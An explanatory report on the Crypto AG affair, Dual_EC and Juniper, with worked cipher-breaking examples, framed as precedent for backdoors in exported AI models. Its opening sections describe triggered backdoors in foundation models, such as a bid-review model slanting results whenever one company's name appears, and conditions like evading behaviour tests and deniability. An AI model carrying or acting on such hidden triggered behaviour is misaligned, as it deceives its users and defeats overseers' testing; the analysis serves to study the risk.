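# Crypto AG, Dual_EC and Juniper as precedents for backdoors in exported AI models

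## What a backdoor is in a cipher machine and in an AI model

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that made cipher machines, which governments used to scramble messages before sending them. From 1970 the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the West German foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned the company and had ciphers that their own side could break built into many of its machines. Foreign ministries and armies bought these machines and relied on them for decades. *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, the Daily Herald's reprint of the Washington Post's investigation, puts the number of customer states at more than 120, while *Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, gives "over sixty".

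In two later cases, the weakness was in a standard and in software rather than in a machine. Dual_EC, a method of generating random numbers, was part of a public American standard, and Juniper Networks, an American firewall maker, used it in software that its customers installed. Governments now also use AI models trained by companies in other countries. Whether a supplier state could do with such a model what the CIA and the BND did with cipher machines depends a good deal on how the two technologies work.

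A backdoor in a cipher machine or an AI model is a deliberately hidden weakness or behaviour that lets someone other than the user read the information passing through the system or steer what it does. Backdoors in cipher machines mattered almost entirely because they let outsiders read messages, but steering may matter more in AI models.

### Keys, keystreams and interception

A cipher machine turns a readable message, the plaintext, into ciphertext. The machines in this report did so by producing a keystream, a long sequence of letters or bits, and combining it with the message one symbol at a time. For example, if the letters A to Z stand for the numbers 0 to 25, adding the keystream RCXH to the plaintext MEET letter by letter, and starting again from A after Z, gives the ciphertext DGBA. The two Es have become a G and a B, so counting common letters no longer helps an eavesdropper. The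 receiver, whose machine produces the same keystream, subtracts it to recover MEET.

Both machines produce the same keystream because their operators set them to the same key, a short secret that fixes where the machine starts. In mechanical machines, the key was a setting of wheels and pins. In later electronic machines, it was the starting content of a shift register, a row of cells that each hold one bit. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, a technical history of the affair, describes how such a register works. At each step the row moves one place to the left, the bit at the left end becomes the next bit of the keystream, and the empty cell on the right takes the sum of the bits in chosen cells (with 1 + 1 counting as 0).

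In a toy version with four cells, the key is 1000 and each new bit is the sum of the two leftmost cells. The register then repeats the same fifteen bits, 100010011010111, forever. The cycle has eight ones and seven zeros, so counting them reveals nothing wrong. Yet anyone who knows the wiring and has seen any four bits in a row can work out all the others. Real machines combined longer registers in more complicated ways to prevent this, but even then a keystream can look random and still be easy to predict for someone who knows how the machine makes it.

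Governments needed cipher machines because their messages crossed territory and airwaves they did not control. An embassy's radio signal reaches every receiver in range, and the sender cannot tell who is listening. Cable traffic is harder to intercept because a listener has to tap the line or get help from the company that runs it. Both are passive interception, the collection of messages as they travel, without touching the sender's equipment. *The CIA rigged foreign spy devices for years* (Kornbluh, 2020) lists telephone calls, telexes, emails and satellite links among the sources of this kind of intelligence.

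Few states could design a good cipher themselves. Dover and Aldrich argue in *Cryptography and the Global South* that many buyers lacked the research capacity to understand the weaknesses of what they bought, and that they trusted Switzerland's reputation for neutrality and advanced technology.

### Secure machines and readable machines

Codebreakers at the American National Security Agency (NSA) called a machine readable if they could break its cipher, and secure or unreadable if they could not. The label depended on the NSA's own computers and knowledge of the design, so a machine that the NSA could read might still have kept its user's messages secret from a neighbouring state.

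According to the Post's report in the Daily Herald, the NSA still had to intercept the traffic and break the code, but Crypto AG's altered designs cut some tasks from months to seconds. The company always made at least two versions of its products, secure ones for friendly governments and rigged ones for the rest.

A standard way to break a cipher is the known-plaintext attack. An eavesdropper who has the ciphertext DGBA, and who knows or guesses that the message was MEET, subtracts the message from the ciphertext and recovers the keystream RCXH. Such guesses are often easy, because official messages open with stock phrases and embassies send home texts that newspapers have already printed. The recovered keystream doesn't help to read the rest of the traffic if the machine is secure, but if the machine is weak, it may be enough to reconstruct the key and read everything else sent under it.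 According to Crypto Museum, a Crypto AG engineer found in 1979 that 100 characters of known plaintext were enough to break the HC-500 series, then the firm's flagship.

According to some early press accounts, the machines sent the key along with the message. Crypto Museum accepts this for only one model, the CSE-280 voice encryptor, which hid the key in the synchronising signal at the start of each transmission. In the other machines, the backdoor was a weakened algorithm. Dover and Aldrich go further and call all the talk of "back doors" untrue, since the machines simply produced weaker ciphers than their buyers expected, sometimes with shorter keys. This disagreement is largely about what the word "backdoor" means. If a designer deliberately weakens a cipher and the seller presents it as strong, the cipher has a hidden weakness that lets an outsider read the messages, so it has a backdoor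 in the sense given above.

Anyone who finds a mathematical weakness in a cipher can exploit it. Dover and Aldrich write that any country that understood the approach and had large computing resources could exploit the Crypto AG machines too. By contrast, only the holder of a particular secret can use an exclusive backdoor, even if everyone knows it exists. Dual_EC made this kind of backdoor possible.

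### What changes when the product is an AI model

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses. A ministry might use one model to translate cables, summarise reports, write software and answer letters from citizens. The developer hands over mainly a file of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. Training adjusts these numbers step by step until the model produces the outputs the developer wants. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, so they cannot be looked up. A mathematician with the full design of a cipher can search it for a flaw, but there is currently no comparable way to work out everything a model will do from its full weights.

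How an AI model is supplied determines who can read users' data and who can change the model. A hosted model runs on the computers of the supplier or a cloud company. Users send it their questions and documents over a network, so the operator may be able to read them without a backdoor. The operator can also replace the model overnight. An open-weight model is one whose weights users can download and run on their own computers, even in a building with no outside connection. The original developer then receives no data and cannot alter the copy.

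Many organisations download an open-weight model as their base model and train it further on their own data, which engineers call fine-tuning. They may then release the result under their own name. Anything the first developer hid in the base model remains in the new model unless the fine-tuning happens to remove it.

A backdoor in a model usually needs a trigger, an input or situation that switches the hidden behaviour on. For example, a model that reviews bids for public contracts might find small faults in all of a certain company's competitors whenever that company's name appears in the file. Its other assessments would be sensible, so testers who never used the name would notice nothing odd.

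A cipher machine's only function is to protect messages on a line where an adversary may already be listening, so when the cipher fails, the listener can read them with no further step. An AI model performs many tasks, and most of its failures expose nothing. For example, a slanted assessment produced on a ministry's own server stays on that server. Whoever planted the backdoor therefore needs another way to get information out, or must settle for steering the model's output.

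Steering doesn't require the attacker to intercept anything, because bad advice or insecure code takes effect immediately. But the attacker may never learn whether the backdoor worked, which was less of a problem for Crypto AG's owners. The NSA knew whether its backdoors worked. When a Crypto AG engineer repaired Syria's machines without permission, the agency noticed because Syrian messages suddenly became unreadable.

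### Six questions for every case

Owning a factory and weakening a cipher would have achieved little on their own. The history of Crypto AG points to six conditions behind its success, and we can ask whether each one holds for any other backdoor, whether in a standard, a firewall or a model.

1. Did buyers trust the seller? Most governments saw a neutral Swiss firm. The Soviet Union and China suspected its Western ties and never became customers, so the machines gave no direct view of the main adversaries.
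2. Did the flaw pass the buyer's tests? The owners came to require rigged algorithms to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests", in the words of the BND history. For a model, the corresponding tests are trials of its behaviour, and the trigger has to stay out of them.
3. Could the owner collect the result? Nigeria once bought a large shipment of machines, and two years later no intelligence had come of it. A company representative found them in a warehouse, still in their packaging. Even a machine in daily use was worthless to the NSA if it could not intercept the signal.
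4. Could only the owner use the flaw? For Crypto AG the answer is at best "partly". Several European services learned to read the machines, and Dover and Aldrich cite a BND veteran who counted the Soviet Union among the beneficiaries.
5. Could the owner replace the flaw when somebody found it? Crypto Museum describes a repair for the HC-520, a portable machine, that consisted of three new memory chips. It defeated the known-plaintext attack and left the machine readable to the NSA, though with more effort.
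6. Could the owner deny it? According to the BND history, flaws also had to be "easily masked as implementation or human errors".

A backdoor can meet these conditions to varying degrees. Access was already not fully exclusive while the Crypto AG operation prospered, and the CIA seems to have tolerated this because of what it could read itself. A backdoor that fails one of the conditions may be less valuable, or more dangerous to its owner, but still useful.

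### How the Crypto AG story came out, and how far to trust it

Newspapers and former employees had accused Crypto AG of rigging its machines since the 1990s, and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (Schneier on Security, 2020) that the rigging "isn't really news". The proof came in February 2020, when the Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF jointly reported on two internal histories they had obtained.

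One account of the Crypto AG operation is a 96-page CIA history finished in 2004. Dover and Aldrich describe it as the summary of a secret three-volume study, which the CIA prepared to share the story with the BND. The other is an oral history by German intelligence veterans, who thought the American version contained mistakes. The Post dates the German account to 2008, while Dover and Aldrich date it to 2011 or 2012. The German papers that Crypto Museum lists are dated from September 2008 to November 2012, so the veterans may well have added to the collection over several years.

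Outsiders still cannot check the full text of either history. The Post's reporters read both in full, but their source allowed them to publish only excerpts. Kornbluh, an analyst at the National Security Archive, a Washington research centre that campaigns for declassification, urged the CIA to release its 96 pages that same month. In March 2020 Greenewald (2020), who runs an online archive of government documents, posted the CIA's reply to a request for Crypto AG papers, in which the agency would neither confirm nor deny that it had any. Crypto Museum holds a draft of the CIA history but says it will not publish it because the text names real people. As of late 2026, neither history appears to have been published in full.

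That leaves room for doubt about authenticity. An anonymous blog post, Intel Today's *CRYPTO AG — “MINERVA A History”* (2020), called the CIA text's title clumsy and its English unlike that of an intelligence document, and complained that other media could not get the text. The complaint about access is fair, but the argument from style is weak, and other evidence counts against it. American and German officials did not dispute the documents, and a former NSA director, Bobby Ray Inman, spoke openly to the Post about the operation's value. The two histories also agree on the essentials, although their authors often argued with each other.

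Some of the evidence does not depend on the leak. The National Security Archive (2020) has collected declassified papers of William Friedman, the American cryptologist who negotiated with Crypto AG's founder in the 1950s. They show the two men discussing machines of differing strength for different groups of countries, with secret marks to tell the instruction booklets apart. The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee also carried out its own inquiry, which found, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), that Swiss foreign intelligence had known of the covert ownership since 1993 and had used that knowledge to decrypt foreign messages. The ownership and the rigging are therefore about as well established as anything in this field.

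The success figures are harder to verify because nearly all of them come from the agencies themselves. According to the best-known figure, roughly 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded at times in the 1980s came from Crypto AG machines. Gizmodo Australia, working from a screenshot of the CIA history, gives 90 percent for the West German service. Dover and Aldrich call the files "self-congratulatory", as one would expect of histories that veterans wrote to commemorate a success. Dover and Aldrich are not complete outsiders either, because they advised the broadcasters, as did the Crypto Museum writers.

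The percentages are shares of the messages that the NSA decoded, not of all the messages that governments sent, so they exclude traffic that nobody intercepted or could break. The Friedman papers stop too early to help, and no outsider has published a count from the original decrypts, which remain classified.

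## 1950–1970: From withholding secure machines to designing readable ones

Boris Hagelin, the founder of Crypto AG, was helping American codebreakers almost twenty years before the CIA and the BND bought his company. Hagelin, a Swedish engineer born in the Russian Empire in 1892, had made a fortune in the Second World War from a portable cipher machine called the M-209. A typewriter company in Syracuse, New York, built about 140,000 of them under his patents. William Friedman, the US Army cryptologist who dealt with him, also came from the Russian Empire, and they had been friends since they met in 1937.

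After the war, Hagelin's business shrank, and in 1947 he sold only 54 machines. But most governments still used his older models, and according to Crypto Museum the United States and Britain could read the traffic of nearly all these governments, including allies. Friedman visited the factory in 1946 and warned that if Hagelin kept improving his designs, "we shall sooner or later be faced with greatly increased difficulties". In February 1951 Hagelin sent a prototype with irregularly moving wheels to the Armed Forces Security Agency (AFSA), which became the NSA the following year. AFSA's methods for breaking his machines did not work on it.

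### An agreement that nobody wrote down

Friedman wanted to pay Hagelin to keep the new machines away from most of the world. *The Gentleman's Agreement* (Reuvers and Simons, 2015), which reconstructs the talks from declassified papers, dates the first proposal to 1951. Reuvers and Simons's later history for Crypto Museum, which draws on the leaked CIA and BND papers, dates it to January 1950, when Hagelin came to Washington hoping for an army order and learned there would be none. The terms are much the same in both accounts. Hagelin would sell only readable machines, the CIA would control sales of the new CX series, and he would receive $700,000. The later account adds a move to the United States for his family and $600 a month as a consultant.

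Friedman made his case in a report of 22 May 1951, which is in the Armed Forces Security Agency's *Hagelin machines, study of* (1951), with many passages blacked out. He described Hagelin's firm as the only one in the world that developed, made and sold cipher machines commercially, so an arrangement with Hagelin could limit what most governments were able to buy. He acknowledged that a rival might enter the market, that the Swedish or Soviet government might take over the company, or that friendly governments might take offence. But he thought a rival would need several years to catch up, trusted Hagelin to keep his word, and concluded that the risks were acceptable.

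The AFSA Committee rejected the plan because it did not trust Hagelin. Friedman submitted a revised version in June 1951 and warned that American codebreakers would be blind within a few years, but the committee refused again.

Hagelin acted as if they had said yes. He kept AFSA informed about his customers, and in 1952 he sent Friedman a nearly finished CX-52 to examine, the first of the new series. According to The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century-III*, a reprint of the Washington Post's account, the two men had shaken hands on a secret agreement over dinner at Washington's Cosmos Club in 1951. Since the committee approved nothing, the agreement was probably a promise between friends that did not bind the American government. AFSA didn't act as if it had a partner to protect. That September it obtained a secrecy order on Hagelin's American patent application for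 the new mechanism, although he had also applied in ten other countries where the order had no force. It withdrew the order six months later.

The next attempt came in 1953, after the British codebreaking agency GCHQ pressed for action. On 5 December Hagelin agreed with Ralph Canine, the NSA's first director, not to sell secure machines to countries on an NSA list, and the NSA would compensate him for lost sales. Two days later the United States Communications Intelligence Board, which had to authorise the deal, rejected it. Some members argued that the NSA was in no position to encourage sales to NATO. Others did not want to show Hagelin the list, because he would learn from it which countries the NSA was spying on. At his meeting with Canine, Hagelin had also suggested that the NSA could design the cipher of the CX-52 itself, which was much closer to what eventually happened.

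In *Report of Visit to Crypto A.G. (Hagelin)*, Friedman (1955) wrote that he went to Zug that February to learn about new machines. Later in the report, as Reuvers and Simons quote it, he called a new proposal "the real object of my visit". This time the board had approved the terms. Hagelin would withhold secure machines from the proscribed countries and continue reporting his sales, without payment. The NSA would tell NATO that the CX-52 was secure if properly used, and would write the machine's manuals. Hagelin accepted immediately and turned down Friedman's offer of a letter of confirmation, saying he wanted nothing on paper.

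Under this "gentleman's agreement", Hagelin gave the Americans customer lists and prototypes. He had also promised them in 1953 first refusal if he ever sold the company. In return he got some favours for his family, including a government job for his wife's cousin, and help in keeping surplus M-209s off the market. Dealers had offered these machines for as little as $2 each in 1947, and Hagelin knew that the American government could ruin his trade by releasing more of them.

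The promises to Hagelin were broken within months. Friedman had a heart attack in April 1955, and without him NSA officials refused to support the machine for NATO. They also still refused to give Hagelin the list of countries he was supposed to avoid selling to. Unsold CX machines piled up in his warehouse. By late 1957 he had quietly sold 347 of them to countries in Asia and the Middle East that the agreement was meant to exclude.

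### The SPARTAN licence

In May 1958 the NSA passed its files on Hagelin to the CIA, which first tried to buy his company for $2 million. Accountants concluded in 1959 that it was worth less than that, and the NSA, whose consent the CIA needed, withdrew its support that October. The CIA settled for a licence, which Hagelin signed on 10 November 1960. The project was codenamed SPARTAN.

According to Crypto Museum, the licence put the old understanding in writing. Hagelin kept his company and could sell anything to NATO countries, Switzerland and Sweden. A chart attached to the agreement set out what he could sell to all other countries. The CIA paid him $600,000 for lost sales and $75,000 a year as a consultant for at least five years, or at least $975,000 in total. The money went through Pan European Corporation, a Swiss company set up for the purpose.

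Because the NSA had not told Hagelin how sensitive Latin America was, he had assumed that he could sell secure machines there. In 1960 he supplied Brazil with a large batch of CX-52s that used tapes of random characters and were unbreakable if used properly. Once the NSA admitted the region's sensitivity, he stopped advertising the CX-52 south of the Mexican border and persuaded the Brazilians to exchange their machines for a readable model, the CX-52-M-27. According to Crypto Museum, by 1969 only Argentina still had a machine that the NSA could not attack, though this apparently refers only to Latin America.

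In 1963 the NSA asked for tighter restrictions, and the CIA paid Hagelin further compensation in four instalments. The CIA also began paying him $10,000 a year to seek customers in countries where the NSA wanted readable machines in use, even though sales there might not be profitable.

### How the pin-wheel machines worked

The front of a C-52 or CX-52 holds six wheels with pins around their edges. The operator sets each pin active or inactive according to the day's key. A drum behind the wheels has 32 bars that can slide sideways, and many of them carry small removable projections called lugs.

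To encipher a letter, the operator selects it on a dial and pulls a lever, which turns the drum once. If a wheel's current pin is active, an arm at that wheel catches the lugs in line with it and pushes their bars to the left. Each moved bar turns the print head by one letter, so the number of moved bars is the keystream value for the letter being enciphered.

For example, suppose only two wheels have an active pin in position, and one moves five bars while the other moves nine different bars. The keystream value is 14. The output alphabet runs backwards, so in the simplest setting the machine subtracts the message letter from the keystream value. With A as 0, the letter E is 4, and 14 − 4 = 10, which is K. The receiver enters K at the same setting and gets 14 − 10 = 4, which is E.

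After each letter, the wheels move on. In the C-52 every wheel moves one place. With wheels of 29, 31, 37, 41, 43 and 47 pins, the first wheel is back at its starting position after 29 letters, the second after 31, and so on. These numbers share no common factor, so all six wheels are back together only after

29 × 31 × 37 × 41 × 43 × 47 = 2,756,205,443 letters.

At one letter a second, the wheels would take 87 years to return to their starting positions, however the operator set the pins. But they move regularly, so a codebreaker who works out their positions at one letter knows them at every later one. The M-209's wheels moved in the same regular way, and Reuvers and Simons note that German codebreakers during the war could solve its messages in under four hours when they had intercepted two with the same key.

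The CX-52 removes this regularity. Teeth on the sliding bars also drive the wheels, some only when their bar has moved and others only when it hasn't. The pins that produce the keystream therefore also determine how far each wheel moves before the next letter, which in the strongest standard version can be anywhere from zero to five places.

The usual CX-52 had six wheels with 47 pins each, according to the historical machines website Cipher Machines and Cryptology, but Crypto Museum lists versions with other wheels. Hagelin built many variants for individual customers. Wessel (2021), in *The Hagelin Cryptographers C-52 and CX-52*, complains of "half-truths" about the differences between the C-52 and CX-52.

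Six 47-pin wheels have 47⁶, or 10,779,215,329, possible combinations of positions, almost four times as many as the C-52 wheels above. How many of these the machine passes through depends on its settings. If all six wheels move one place per letter, they return to their starting positions after only 47 letters.

In a simplified machine with two 47-pin wheels, a few pins can determine whether the wheels return to their starting positions after 47 letters or 2,209. The first wheel moves one place per letter. The second also moves one place, plus an extra place whenever the first has an active pin in position. After 47 letters, the first wheel is back at its start, and the second has moved 47 places plus one for each active pin on the first. If the first wheel has no active pins, the second is also back at its start, and the cycle is 47 letters long. If the first wheel has 1 to 46 active pins,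 the second ends up somewhere else, and the pair needs 47 × 47 = 2,209 letters to return.

Adding a third wheel that takes its extra steps from the second does not lengthen this cycle. Over 2,209 letters, each active pin on the second wheel comes into position exactly 47 times, so the third wheel makes a whole number of turns and also ends where it started. An operator who added this wheel would expect a much stronger machine and could not tell from the pins that the cycle was no longer than before.

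The Swiss National Museum's *The CX-52 cipher machine and an espionage scandal* describes the CX-52 as "completely secure" when operated correctly. Customers had no simple way to know how to operate it correctly. The cipher board of the Norwegian armed forces studied the machine, probably a prototype, for six weeks in early 1952 and sent NATO its analysis that May. According to Crypto Museum's *Hagelin CX-52*, the board found it very easy to set up a short cycle and knew of no way to choose a key that would guarantee a long cycle. It judged the machine unfit for practical use.

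### Weaker models for some customers

The simplest way to keep a country's messages readable was to sell it a weaker machine. Hagelin marked CX-52 variants with secret letters that did not appear on the nameplate, so two customers could own machines with the same model name but very different strengths. When Friedman visited in 1955, Hagelin went through his sales country by country. Belgium had more than 200 of the strong CX-52a, while Brazil had 60 of the weak CX-52c and Argentina 13. When Friedman suggested treating Yugoslavia as a Soviet satellite, Hagelin answered, "That's OK with me if you want it that way."

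| Model | What produced the keystream | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| C-52 | Wheels that all move one place per letter | Offered to Egypt, Iraq and Indonesia, among others |
| CX-52a | Wheels that move irregularly, up to five places | Belgium, France, Portugal |
| CX-52c | Wheels that move as in the older machines | Brazil, Argentina |
| CX-52/RT | A tape of random characters, used once | Meant for NATO, Switzerland and Sweden |
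| CD-55 | Pocket device, similar to the M-209 | Anyone |
| CD-57 | Pocket device with irregular movement | NATO and friendly countries |

One source of the CX-52c's weakness was its wheels, which had 25, 26, 34, 38, 42 and 46 pins. Five of these numbers are even, which shortens the cycle after which the wheels return to their starting positions. When each wheel moves one place per letter, as in the older machines, the cycle is 101,405,850 letters, one twenty-seventh as long as that of the C-52 wheels above. The regular movement was a more serious weakness than the short cycle, since no customer would send a hundred million letters under one key.

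The deception went furthest with the two pocket devices, the green CD-55 and the grey CD-57. Their cases had the same shape, so users could not see from the outside that the mechanisms differed. The NSA could easily break the CD-55. The CD-57 had a mechanism similar to the CX-52's, and its owner could replace that mechanism with a random-tape attachment.

By 1957 Crypto AG was making every machine in three grades, with the highest going to the West. Hagelin suggested Finland, Switzerland and Pakistan for the middle grade, and put the Middle East, India, Indonesia and the Soviet bloc in the lowest.

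This method worked only as long as customers couldn't buy secure machines elsewhere. In 1951 Friedman could say that Hagelin had no commercial rivals, but by 1957 the German company Siemens had sold random-tape equipment to Yugoslavia and probably to Egypt and India. Hagelin complained that he was losing business to a competitor without such restrictions. When a customer bought a secure machine from Siemens, the NSA also lost the ability to read that customer's traffic.

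### Different manuals for different customers

A manual could weaken a CX-52's encryption by recommending settings with a short cycle. A clerk who followed it would then send messages that eavesdroppers could read. The machine itself needed no change, so a foreign expert could take it apart and find nothing wrong.

Accounts differ on when this began. Reuvers and Simons wrote in 2015 that two NSA cryptologists, Harold Stukey and Francis Raven, produced the CX-52 manual after the 1955 agreement, and thought it likely that they used it to weaken the cipher. They also reported that Hagelin told Friedman in 1957 that he had written the manuals himself because the NSA had not helped, with a different version for each grade of machine. In its later history, Crypto Museum says that the NSA's manuals of the 1950s never materialised, and dates the decision to rewrite the manuals to the 1963 revision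 of the licence.

The later date seems more reliable for manuals that the NSA rigged, because the 2015 article relied on heavily censored papers, while the later article could draw on the CIA's own history. The Friedman letters in the National Security Archive's collection show him preparing a CX-52 booklet in 1955, but not that any customer received it. Some physical evidence also points to different manuals in the early 1960s. Crypto Museum compared the general CX-52 manual of January 1962 with one that came with a machine for the French military police in 1963. Both have the same document number, but the French manual gives more advice on proper use.

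Better advice could undo the effect of a bad manual, but not of a weaker mechanism. In 1957 Hagelin's son Bo, who sold machines in the Americas, was visiting the embassies in Washington with literature on how to use the equipment properly. Friedman asked Hagelin to intervene, but Hagelin replied that the NSA was in a far better position to handle Bo because he was an American citizen. A competent cipher office could also find the short cycles for itself, as the Norwegians had done before the machine went on sale.

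### The CX-52M

In 1965 Peter Jenks, a mathematician at the NSA, found a way to remove this visible flaw while keeping the machine readable. He modified the CX-52 so that it always produced a long cycle, but its wheels followed a pattern the NSA could predict. Hagelin knew what Jenks had done but said nothing. Crypto AG advertised the new CX-52M as more secure, and customers ordered it in large numbers.

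As the arithmetic of the C-52 shows, an entirely predictable movement can produce a cycle of billions of letters. Jenks exploited this difference between a long cycle and an unpredictable one. A buyer who tested for short cycles, as the Norwegian board had, would have rejected the CX-52 and accepted the CX-52M, although the CX-52 was the stronger machine when used carefully. A well-written manual could not help the buyer either, because every setting of the CX-52M was weak.

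Crypto Museum mentions Brazil's CX-52-M-27 in connection with the events of 1960, five years before the date it gives for Jenks's design. The machine may have been an early relative of this model, or the exchange may have taken several years.

### From denial to active measures

Jenks could apply the same idea to shift registers, the electronic circuits that were about to replace pin-wheels. He worked out how to build one whose output looked random but which the NSA could break if it paid for special machines. The NSA would have to design the cipher itself, as Hagelin had suggested in 1953, and by March 1965 it had done so for the H-460, Crypto AG's first electronic machine.

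Crypto Museum, drawing on the CIA history, describes this as the change from a "denial operation" to "active measures". In a denial operation, the CIA and the NSA tried to keep secure machines out of certain countries, and the CIA had to compensate Hagelin for the sales he gave up. At best, a country kept using its existing weak cipher. If it found another supplier, the payments achieved nothing.

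Once the NSA wrote the cipher, Crypto AG could offer the same country a modern machine that seemed better than its old one. The CIA no longer had to hold back sales to the countries whose messages it most wanted to read, and could place readable machines wherever Crypto AG found a buyer. According to Crypto Museum, the CIA and the NSA had not foreseen this when they agreed to the licence, and by 1967 SPARTAN had exceeded their "wildest expectations".

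## 1970–1990: The secret purchase of Crypto AG and its readable electronic machines

The SPARTAN licence was an agreement with Boris Hagelin, so the CIA could lose its hold on Crypto AG if he sold the company or died. His wife died in November 1966, and the agency feared that Hagelin, who was 74, might soon retire. Within weeks, André Mueller of the French cipher bureau offered to buy the company for the French and West German governments. Hagelin reported the offer to his CIA case officer.

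The Americans hesitated for more than two years. According to Crypto Museum, the CIA liked the idea of supplying rigged machines to chosen countries, but the NSA saw only a technical role for itself and turned the Germans down in March 1969. The NSA reconsidered that September, when Hagelin reported that the Germans still wanted to buy the company. The CIA and the BND agreed to become equal partners and to exclude the French.

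The BND's budget was too small to cover its half, and it did not want to tell West German politicians about the deal, so it asked the electronics company Siemens to provide the money and become a half-owner. Siemens backed out in December 1969. The BND then briefed the Chancellor's intelligence coordinator, who was delighted and secured the money.

Hagelin sold Crypto AG on 4 June 1970 for 25 million Swiss francs, payable in three instalments. Crypto Museum converts this to about $7 million, while the Post's report in the Daily Herald gives $5.75 million. The lower figure fits the exchange rate of the time, about 4.3 francs to the dollar. The higher one may date from 1967, when the Germans expected to pay 25 to 30 million francs.

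### How the owners hid themselves

Crypto AG's ownership was already hard to trace because Hagelin had arranged it to save tax. It belonged to a Liechtenstein holding company, the Anstalt Europäische Handelsgesellschaft (AEH). On paper, AEH belonged to an entity run by a local law firm, Marxer and Goop, but that entity had signed away its rights on a transfer form that left the new owner's name blank. The rights belonged to whoever held the papers, as with bearer shares, which are not registered in anyone's name.

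The agencies kept this structure and added layers to it:

1. On 1 June 1970 the West German federal property administration, which the BND often used as a cover, agreed to pass the money to a trustee in Munich, the Deutsche Treuhand Gesellschaft.
2. In a contract dated 2 June, the trustee bought the rights to AEH from Hagelin's family foundation.
3. The law firm's entity became the owner on paper once more and issued a blank transfer form to the trustee.
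4. The trustee passed the form to the property administration, which gave it to the BND.
5. On 12 June the BND transferred half of the shares to the CIA.

The law firm therefore thought the trustee was the owner, and the trustee thought the property administration was. According to Crypto Museum, neither knew that the CIA was involved. But the lawyers must have understood that their client wanted secrecy, because the BND history, quoted in the Daily Herald, describes their fee as payment "less for the extensive work but more for their silence and acceptance".

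If anyone asked who owned Crypto AG, Siemens would pretend to be the owner. The story was believable because Siemens already advised the company on its products in return for five percent of sales. The agencies also planned to let French and Swedish intelligence believe this story. They did not inform the Swiss government, so that it could deny knowledge if the operation was exposed, but they assumed that Hagelin would tell the government himself.

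Few people inside the company knew who owned it. Crypto Museum's history *Crypto AG* describes the ownership as a mystery "supposedly even to the management". Sture Nyberg, who became chief executive when Hagelin retired in 1970, was the only board member who knew about the CIA's involvement. Hagelin's son Bo never learned of the sale. He died in a car crash near Washington in November 1970, and the Post found no indication of foul play.

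The two agencies set company policy at regular secret meetings. The CIA ran its side from a base in Munich, at first on an American military site and later in the attic of a building next to the US consulate. The BND kept the accounts and handed over the CIA's share of the profits in cash in an underground car park.

The structure also helped the company deny accusations. Around 2000, after new press reports about rigged machines, chief executive Armin Huber pointed to the Liechtenstein holding company and argued that this arrangement made outside involvement impossible.

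### How an algorithm reached the factory

The agencies owned the company but did not control its engineers, who did not know whom they worked for. NSA representatives visited the factory in August 1970 and found that the engineers modified machines for almost any customer who asked. An engineer who was only trying to help a customer could easily remove a backdoor.

The agencies therefore supplied their algorithms through outside advisers. On the American side, the NSA designed an algorithm and passed it to Intercom Associates, a cover firm staffed with NSA and CIA experts. Intercom either advised Crypto AG's developers directly or gave the algorithm to Motorola, an American electronics company, which built it into products it developed for Crypto AG.

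On the German side, the designs came from the national cipher authority, the Zentralstelle für das Chiffrierwesen (ZfCh). It passed them to Siemens, whose advisory board, the Beirat, recommended them to Crypto AG. An algorithm from a German or American intelligence agency therefore looked to Crypto AG's engineers in Switzerland like technical advice from a large electronics company.

The arrangement left some written evidence. Minutes of a meeting at Motorola in August 1975 list Nora Mackebee of the NSA and Herb Frank of the CIA as representatives of Intercom. According to the Post, NSA officials who posed as Intercom consultants at meetings in Zug gave their real names, which an employee wrote down. The Baltimore Sun obtained such notes twenty years later.

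Executives often let their staff believe that the algorithms came from Siemens. This did not explain why engineers had to replace their own algorithms with ones they could see were weaker. Heinz Wagner, who came from Siemens and succeeded Nyberg in January 1976, told a few researchers that the company "was not entirely free to do what it wanted". They took this to mean that the German government was imposing limits. Dover and Aldrich think it would be extraordinary if nobody beyond the few informed managers had realised what was happening.

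Wagner had learned about ciphers in a training course at the NSA and could not defend an algorithm against a mathematician. In 1979 the agencies recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor who could. He became the company's scientific adviser and answered only to the chief executive. Every six weeks he secretly met NSA and ZfCh cryptologists to work out new algorithms, then gave the designs to the engineers. His academic reputation made it hard for anyone in the research department to overrule him.

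### Breaking a four-cell shift register

The new electronic machines used shift registers, like the four-cell toy register described earlier. Starting from the key 1000, that register produces the keystream 100010011010111 and then repeats it. Four cells can hold 16 patterns, but 0000 leads only back to itself, so no four-cell register of this kind can run for more than 15 steps before repeating.

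Counting pairs of bits reveals as little as counting single bits. If the sequence is read as a circle, the pairs 01, 10 and 11 each occur four times and 00 occurs three times, which is the most even split possible for 15 pairs.

Now suppose that a codebreaker knows that the register has four cells, but knows neither the key nor which cells feed the new bit. The codebreaker has guessed part of a message and recovered the first eight keystream bits, 10001001. Let a, b, c and d stand for the four cells from left to right, with the value 1 if a cell feeds the new bit and 0 if it doesn't. Each keystream bit from the fifth onwards depends on the four bits before it:

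- The fifth bit is 1 and follows 1000, so a = 1.
- The sixth bit is 0 and follows 0001, so d = 0.
- The seventh bit is 0 and follows 0010, so c = 0.
- The eighth bit is 1 and follows 0100, so b = 1.

The codebreaker has now worked out that the first two cells are wired to produce the new bit. The key was 1000, the first four bits of the keystream. Eight known bits are enough to produce the whole keystream, however long the message is.

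For example, a computer stores the letter M as 01001101. Adding the first eight keystream bits, 10001001, gives the ciphertext 11000100. If the codebreaker guesses that the message starts with M, adding M to this ciphertext recovers those keystream bits, and the four steps above then yield the next eight, 10101111. If the next eight bits of ciphertext are 11101010, adding the predicted keystream gives 01000101, the code for E, so the codebreaker learns the second letter without guessing it.

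Lengthening the register extends its cycle much faster than it increases the amount of text a codebreaker needs. With n cells, the cycle can be as long as 2ⁿ − 1 bits, but a codebreaker can reconstruct it from 2n known bits. A single register with 64 cells can produce about 18 billion billion bits before it repeats, and 128 known bits are enough to reconstruct them all. A teleprinter uses five bits per letter, so the codebreaker would need to guess 26 letters of the text.

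A keystream that repeats too soon is weak in another way. In the toy register, the first and sixteenth bits of a message are encrypted with the same keystream bit. If a codebreaker adds the two ciphertext bits, the keystream cancels out and leaves the sum of the two message bits. In a long message, the codebreaker can line up stretches of text encrypted with the same keystream and use likely wording to work out both, without any known plaintext.

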